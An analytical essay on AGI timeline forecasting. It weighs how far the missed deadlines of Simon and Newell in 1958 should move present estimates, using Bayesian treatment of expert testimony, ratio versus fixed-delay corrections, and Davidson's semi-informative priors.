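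AI use at work exceeded the LEAP panel's forecast, but this is not evidence that AI spread faster than the panel expected. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the true figure as 5.7%. But the panel had seen an estimate of 2% for November 2024. Murphy and colleagues explain that the researchers who made that estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel expected the share to double in about a year, but if 4.1% is right, it grew by less than half. The range is so wide that the true growth is very uncertain.

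Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. A forecast of mass unemployment based on the test scores would have been wrong.

Much of this evidence fits a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become more *impressive* at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more *useful* at the rate people with long timelines predict. The main exception is the revenue figures, which show that companies and consumers are paying for AI, though this spending does not measure how much human work AI can replace.

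Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts were also more accurate about technology than about society. In 2021, before he helped write *AI 2027*, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year sketch of the next five years. He foresaw chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents, and he called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, neither of which happened as he described. Nardo (2026) reviews these claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and finds that the technical ones mostly held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

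Kokotajlo's essay is unusually relevant because it forecast five years of progress, the same span as a short timeline. But people study it because so much of it came true, while confident forecasts from 2021 that got everything wrong have been forgotten. Its success shows that someone could foresee five years of technical progress, but it doesn't show that forecasters usually do.

### What carries over to a date for AGI

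The evidence so far suggests that the people who forecast test scores best don't also give the best dates for AGI. Among the volunteers who made predictions for 2025, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions with known answers had no clear relation to people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if only one of them thinks the tests measure most of what matters.

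The choice of questions also biases the forecasting record. A forecast can be scored only if its outcome can be checked, and developers can train AI on work that is easy to check. *Hurtling through 2026* makes this point about the blog's own milestones, and does not treat their early arrival as automatically raising the chance of more extreme events. In 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* says it became apparent as the year went on that this was not really happening.

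The surveys' errors on mathematics are a good reason to expect AI to master other checkable skills sooner than experts say. They are a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner if AGI requires competence in every office job. They are still some evidence for an earlier date, because a panel that expected 14% on a programming test and saw 33% within weeks was probably too pessimistic about some of the abilities AGI needs.

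Forecasts by the heads of AI companies should instead be moved later, by an amount that depends on how their errors grow as they forecast further ahead. In January 2025 Amodei expected something like AGI by 2026 or 2027. If milestones arrive up to a year later than leaders predict, however far ahead they forecast, his later date moves to the end of 2028. If milestones take up to 3 times as long as leaders predict, it moves to late 2033, which is too late to count as a short timeline.

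The few cases available favour the view that forecasts are off by a factor, so longer forecasts miss by more years. Leaders' six-month forecasts ran up to a year late, Hinton's five-year forecast is more than five years late, and Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast of a chess champion was 29.5 years late. But Hinton's and Simon's forecasts are among the best-known failures in the field, so errors probably grow more slowly than these cases suggest. Berliner, who was also building the technology, was off by only a year.

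## How far should the 1958 record move an estimate made today?

Simon and Newell's missed deadlines should lower today's estimate of the probability of AGI within five years by a few percentage points at most, and not at all if the estimate already allows for them. A forecaster could use the record to trust experts less when they say AGI is near, to lengthen the timelines they give, or to count the decades since the 1950s as failed attempts. Each use depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The numbers below are illustrative unless they come from a named source or the record already described, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

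### Experts who say "soon"

A forecast that AGI is near is a kind of testimony, and it resembles a smoke alarm. What the alarm tells you depends on how often it sounds when there is a fire and how often it sounds when somebody is making toast. Write S for "AGI arrives by the end of 2031" and E for "experts say that it will". Bayes' rule is then

P(S | E) = P(E | S) P(S) / [P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | not S) P(not S)].

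P(S) is the prior, the probability that AGI is near given all the other evidence. P(E | S) is the probability that experts say "soon" when AGI is near, and P(E | not S) is the false-alarm rate, the probability that they say "soon" when it is not.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of AGI by 2031 is 20%, and that experts predict it in 90% of the cases where it does arrive by then. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, AGI arrives by 2031 in 200, and experts predict it in 180 of those. If their false-alarm rate is 30%, they also predict it in 240 of the other 800, so their forecast is right in 180 of the 420 worlds where they make it, or 43%. If the false-alarm rate is 80%, there are 640 false alarms, and the forecast is right in 180 of 820 worlds, or 22%.

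| Illustrative false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after experts say "soon" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 18% |

Discounting unreliable testimony returns the estimate to the level the other evidence supports, but no lower. If your smoke alarm goes off every morning, you learn nothing from it, but you also have no reason to think your house is safer than your neighbour's.

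Expert predictions that AGI will arrive soon are, however, evidence against short timelines if experts are more likely to make them when AGI is far away than when it is near. That could happen if companies made bold promises when they were short of money and went quiet when they were close to succeeding. If experts had a 60% chance of saying "soon" when AGI was near and a 90% chance when it was not, the 20% prior would fall to 14%. Simon's record cannot establish such a pattern, because AGI was not near in 1957 and nobody has yet observed what experts say when it is.

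The 1958 record affects this calculation by raising the false-alarm rate. Suppose that, leaving 1958 aside, a reader puts the rate at 50%, with as much confidence as if they had seen five false alarms in ten past occasions. Counting Simon and Newell's predictions as one more false alarm raises the rate to 55% (6 out of 11) and lowers the final probability from 31% to 29%. Counting them as four would lower it to 26%. The four predictions had too much in common to count separately, so the fall should be closer to two points than five.

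Even a two-point shift is more than the record justifies, because Simon and Newell never said that AGI was five years away. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Apart from the "three to eight years" that Minsky denied saying, the AI founders' dated forecasts of general intelligence all allowed at least 16 years. Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 was badly wrong, but it correctly implied that AGI would not arrive within five years.

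Experts in 2026 also disagree with one another. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"; Lee, 2026) compares the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median is 2050, with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of the review's forecasts for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Lee complains that nobody will know how to score it. That also makes it poor testimony, since we can't learn a false-alarm rate from forecasts that never clearly fail.

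A panel's forecast of "not soon" is also evidence. Suppose the panel would say this 50% of the time if AGI were near and 80% of the time if it were not. If the enthusiasts' false-alarm rate is 80%, the panel's forecast lowers the estimate from 22% to 15%. The estimate falls below the prior because of that forecast, not because of the enthusiasts' bad record. Experts have recently tended to underestimate AI, which is a reason to raise the 50% figure and would weaken the effect.

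### Stretching the date

Another way to use the record is to start with a forecaster's date and move it later. Computers took 39.5 years to win the chess match instead of the predicted ten, so they took about 4 times as long and were about 30 years late. For a forecast made in late 2026, multiplying the wait by 4 gives a very different date from adding 30 years.

| Illustrative correction | One-year forecast becomes | Five-year forecast becomes |
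|---|---|---|
| None | late 2027 | late 2031 |
| 1.5 times as long | mid-2028 | mid-2034 |
| 4 times as long | late 2030 | late 2046 |
| 1 year late | late 2028 | late 2032 |
| 30 years late | late 2057 | late 2061 |

The chess result fits equally well with milestones taking 4 times as long as predicted and with milestones arriving 30 years late. Any single case would fit both a ratio and a fixed delay, so we need forecasts of different lengths to choose between them.

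Short forecasts rule out a fixed delay of 30 years. Progress toward the events that *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 ran at roughly two thirds to three quarters of the predicted pace, whereas a 30-year delay would have pushed those events into the 2050s. The long forecasts that Mullins scored also suggest that errors grow with the length of the forecast. She allowed a margin of three years for a ten-year forecast and seven and a half years for a 25-year forecast. The long forecasts passed at about the same rate as the short ones, but they would have passed far more often if the typical error were a fixed number of years.

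So a ratio fits the history better than a fixed delay, but the history doesn't specifically support a ratio of 4. The ratio is about 1.3 to 1.5 for the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, 1 to 3 under Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders, and 0.9 for Berliner's chess forecast. Simon and Newell's ratio is at the high end of the measured cases, and their predictions are among those cases because they failed.

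It makes more sense to use a range of ratios of actual to predicted time than a single ratio. For example, ten past forecasts might include three with a ratio of 1, three with 2, two with 4 and two with 10. If a one-year forecast of AGI is drawn from the same pool, it has an 80% chance of coming true within five years, while a five-year forecast has only a 30% chance. Adding the chess result, with its ratio of about 4, lowers the five-year forecast's chance to 27% but raises the one-year forecast's to 82%, because a one-year forecast that takes four years still comes true by the end of 2030.

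That odd result exposes a weakness of the method. A forecaster can get an earlier corrected date just by predicting an earlier one. If someone says "next year" every year from 2020 and the event happens in 2030, the actual wait is 10 times the predicted wait for the first forecast and equal to it for the last, so no single ratio describes their forecasts.

Multiplying the time remaining in a forecast also magnifies every revision to it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. With a ratio of 4, the corrected date moves from about the end of 2041 to the spring of 2035, a shift of almost seven years caused by Kokotajlo's shift of one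 and a half.

It is also unclear whose forecasts should be lengthened. The expert panel's median for AGI is 2050, which is 24 years away, and multiplying that by four would move it to 2122. Hardly anyone would make that correction, since the panel's recent errors were mostly in predicting milestones later than they arrived. Scott Alexander's objection to the coffee story on Astral Codex Ten was that before correcting for one bias, you have to find out whether the opposite bias is larger. That applies here too, and for AI forecasts the answer seems to depend on who is forecasting.

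### Seventy years without AGI

A third approach is to set predictions aside and consider only how long people have tried to build AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and learned each year only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

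Laplace's rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Applied to the 64 years without AGI up to the end of 2020, it gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. However, the same rule implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten, which is too high given how long ambitious research takes.

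Davidson therefore replaced the 2 in Laplace's formula with a larger number, *m*. After N years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (N + m),

so 1/m is the chance in the very first year. To get the chance over several years, multiply together the yearly chances of failure and subtract the product from 1. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success within the next k years is

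k / (N + m + k − 1).

The result depends mainly on m. Davidson chose it by looking at other ambitious scientific goals, technologies that transformed society, other technologies people are now trying to build, and famous mathematical conjectures. He gave most weight to the scientific goals, where 11 successes had taken a median of 75 years, though he noted that a list of successes is a biased sample. He settled on a range of 100 to 1,000 for m, with 300 as his central figure. If m is 300, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years of work and a 50% chance in the first 300.

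For the period from 2021 to 2036, the formula gives 16 / 379, or about 4%. If m is 100 it gives 9%, and if m is 1,000 it gives 1.5%.

With 70 years of failure by the end of 2026 and m at 300, the same formula gives a chance of AGI by the end of 2031 of 5 / 374, or 1.3%. With no failures, the chance would be 1.6%, so the 70 years without AGI lower it by only about a fifth. The reduction is small because setting m at 300 already assumes that quick success is unlikely.

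Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, similarly concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 is a good reason not to put the probability of AGI by 2036 above about 15%, but cannot justify putting it much below 5%. Anyone whose estimate is far lower must either have thought from the outset that AGI would take many centuries or be relying on evidence about AI itself.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort when a field is growing fast. Davidson offers an alternative, counting a trial each time the research effort grows by 4%, a typical year's growth for a scientific field. In his preferred source, AI research grew by 11% a year. That amounts to nearly three trials a year and doubles the central estimate for 2036 to 8%. He also tried counting a trial for every 20% rise in the computing power used for the largest AI system, which gave a central estimate of 15%.

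Counting this way adds past failures as well as future trials. On Davidson's figures, computing power for the largest system grew by nearly 18 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, which makes about 220 failed trials instead of 64. If computing power has quadrupled every year since then and continues to do so until 2031 (an illustrative rate), the next five years contain 38 more trials, and the chance of AGI in those years is about 6%, compared with 1.3% without the rapid growth. If spending on computing levels off, the chance falls back towards 1.3%.

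Davidson combined these methods, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and reached an overall estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, within a range from 1% to 18%. He calculated that this would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It had not, so 4.6% is now the relevant figure on his 2021 inputs.

The start date has little effect on the estimate when m is 300. With calendar years as trials, starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to only 4.8%. The start date matters more for someone who thought AGI would be easy. With m at 50, the same change raises the estimate from 12% to 19%.

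One objection to the simple model is that it assumes a fixed chance of success each year, whereas each step in research builds on earlier ones and success in 1957 was practically impossible. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about fifty years, these models gave yearly chances of success within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results are similar because neither kind of model includes information about how many steps remain.

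An accurate record of slow progress can still fail to predict what happens once methods change, as one of Davidson's own comparisons shows. He put the chance of solving a notable mathematical conjecture in any given year at about 1 in 170, which implies 0.3 solutions in six months for a list of 100 such problems. By djbinder's count, people and machines resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months of 2026.

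### Counting one failure twice

Davidson's method and the record of failed forecasts overlap, so a careless reader can count the same years against AGI twice. Simon said in 1960 that machines would do all human work within twenty years. Nobody had built such machines by 1980, but the years up to 1980 are already among the 70 failures in the formula. Anyone who knows that there was no AGI in 1980 can deduce that Simon's forecast failed, so the failure is no further evidence of how hard AGI is. It is evidence about forecasters and belongs in the false-alarm rate.

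Davidson illustrates the error with a thought experiment. A coin toss decides how a button works. After heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and after tails only 1%. You press it once and hear nothing, so your probability of heads should fall from 50% to 17%. Now suppose you had already heard the silence when you chose your starting probability, and chose 17% because of it. If you then update on the same silent press, you count it twice and get 4%.

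Davidson gives the warning when discussing how to choose between versions of his model. A forecaster should not give a version a low initial weight because it implied early success, since the years of failure will reduce its weight anyway. Similarly, a reader who halves an estimate because AI has "been twenty years away for seventy years", and then trusts today's forecasters less for the same reason, counts the same failures twice. Halving is also far too large a reduction, since all seventy years together justify a cut of about a fifth in Davidson's central case.

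The chess deadline is slightly different, because a computer could have become champion without AGI. But slow computers help explain the absence of both, and someone who already knows how slow computers were in 1967 learns little more from the missed deadline.

Correcting a forecast's date and also discounting the forecaster's testimony is another way to count the same optimism twice. A prior taken from a survey of experts already contains their testimony, so it should not be combined with that testimony in Bayes' rule as though it came from other evidence. Davidson left researchers' opinions out of his model, which makes it a cleaner starting point.

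Optimists can make the same mistake in the other direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in November 2026, mainly because of METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Someone who raises their own probability because of METR's estimate, and raises it again because the AI Futures Project says "soon", has counted the estimate twice. Ten forecasters who have all read the same report don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, three independent experts would raise a 20% prior to 87%, but three who merely repeat each other would raise it only to 43%.

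### What the evidence of 2026 adds

Unlike Davidson's hermit, people in 2026 have seen AI systems, and most of the disagreement about short timelines is about those systems.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is the most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

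A result that surprising should raise some doubts about the measurement. Suppose METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the chance that the speed-up is real rises only to 25%. If the 10% were 1% instead, the chance would rise to 77%. The model behind the 4% could also be at fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with it but reached no firm conclusion.

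Other, weaker evidence points the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores and checked how well each predicted scores it had not been fitted to. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. That supports faster progress, but a new kind of model can cause a burst of progress without AI doing any of the research.

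Self-reports are weaker evidence still. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly. He also thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun.

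Even if progress really is accelerating, predicting a date requires some idea of how far there is left to go. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed as a "huge" weakness of their earlier method that nobody knows what length of task an AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would be enough. In the spring, Kokotajlo had cut his own figure for that length from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. This may have been a good judgement, but it wasn't a measurement. At four months per doubling, his estimate at the time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

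Estimates from models that use evidence about AI have nevertheless moved a long way from Davidson's 2021 figures. In 2023 he published a model that allowed for AI improving AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that this model moved an earlier model's median date from 2053 to 2043, and adds that even 2043 now feels rather late.

The comparison of this evidence with the 1958 record starts from an illustrative 5% probability of AGI by the end of 2031, towards the top of the 1% to 6% range that Davidson's formula gave above. If the direct evidence of 2026 is five times as probable when AGI is near as when it is far away, the estimate rises to 21%. Adding experts who say "soon", with a 60% false-alarm rate, raises it to 28%, counting only what they know beyond the published evidence. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

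| Illustrative input | Range tried | Probability of AGI by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 80% down to 50% | 23% to 32% |
| Starting probability | 1% to 10% | 7% to 45% |
| Likelihood ratio of the direct evidence | 1 to 20 | 7% to 61% |

Counting Simon and Newell as one more false alarm, as in the earlier example, multiplies the odds of AGI by about 0.92. Direct evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 would cancel that. The evidence of 2026 therefore outweighs the 1958 record unless we would have been almost as likely to see the same evidence with AGI decades away.

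Some informed people think something close to that. If AI's gains in mathematics and code do not carry over to work whose quality is hard to check, the likelihood ratio is not far above 1. If they do carry over, or if AI can soon find better ways to train AI for that work, a ratio of 20 is not absurd. This assumption changes the answer more than any other in the table, and the way to test it is to measure how fast AI is improving in subjects where a computer cannot check the answers.
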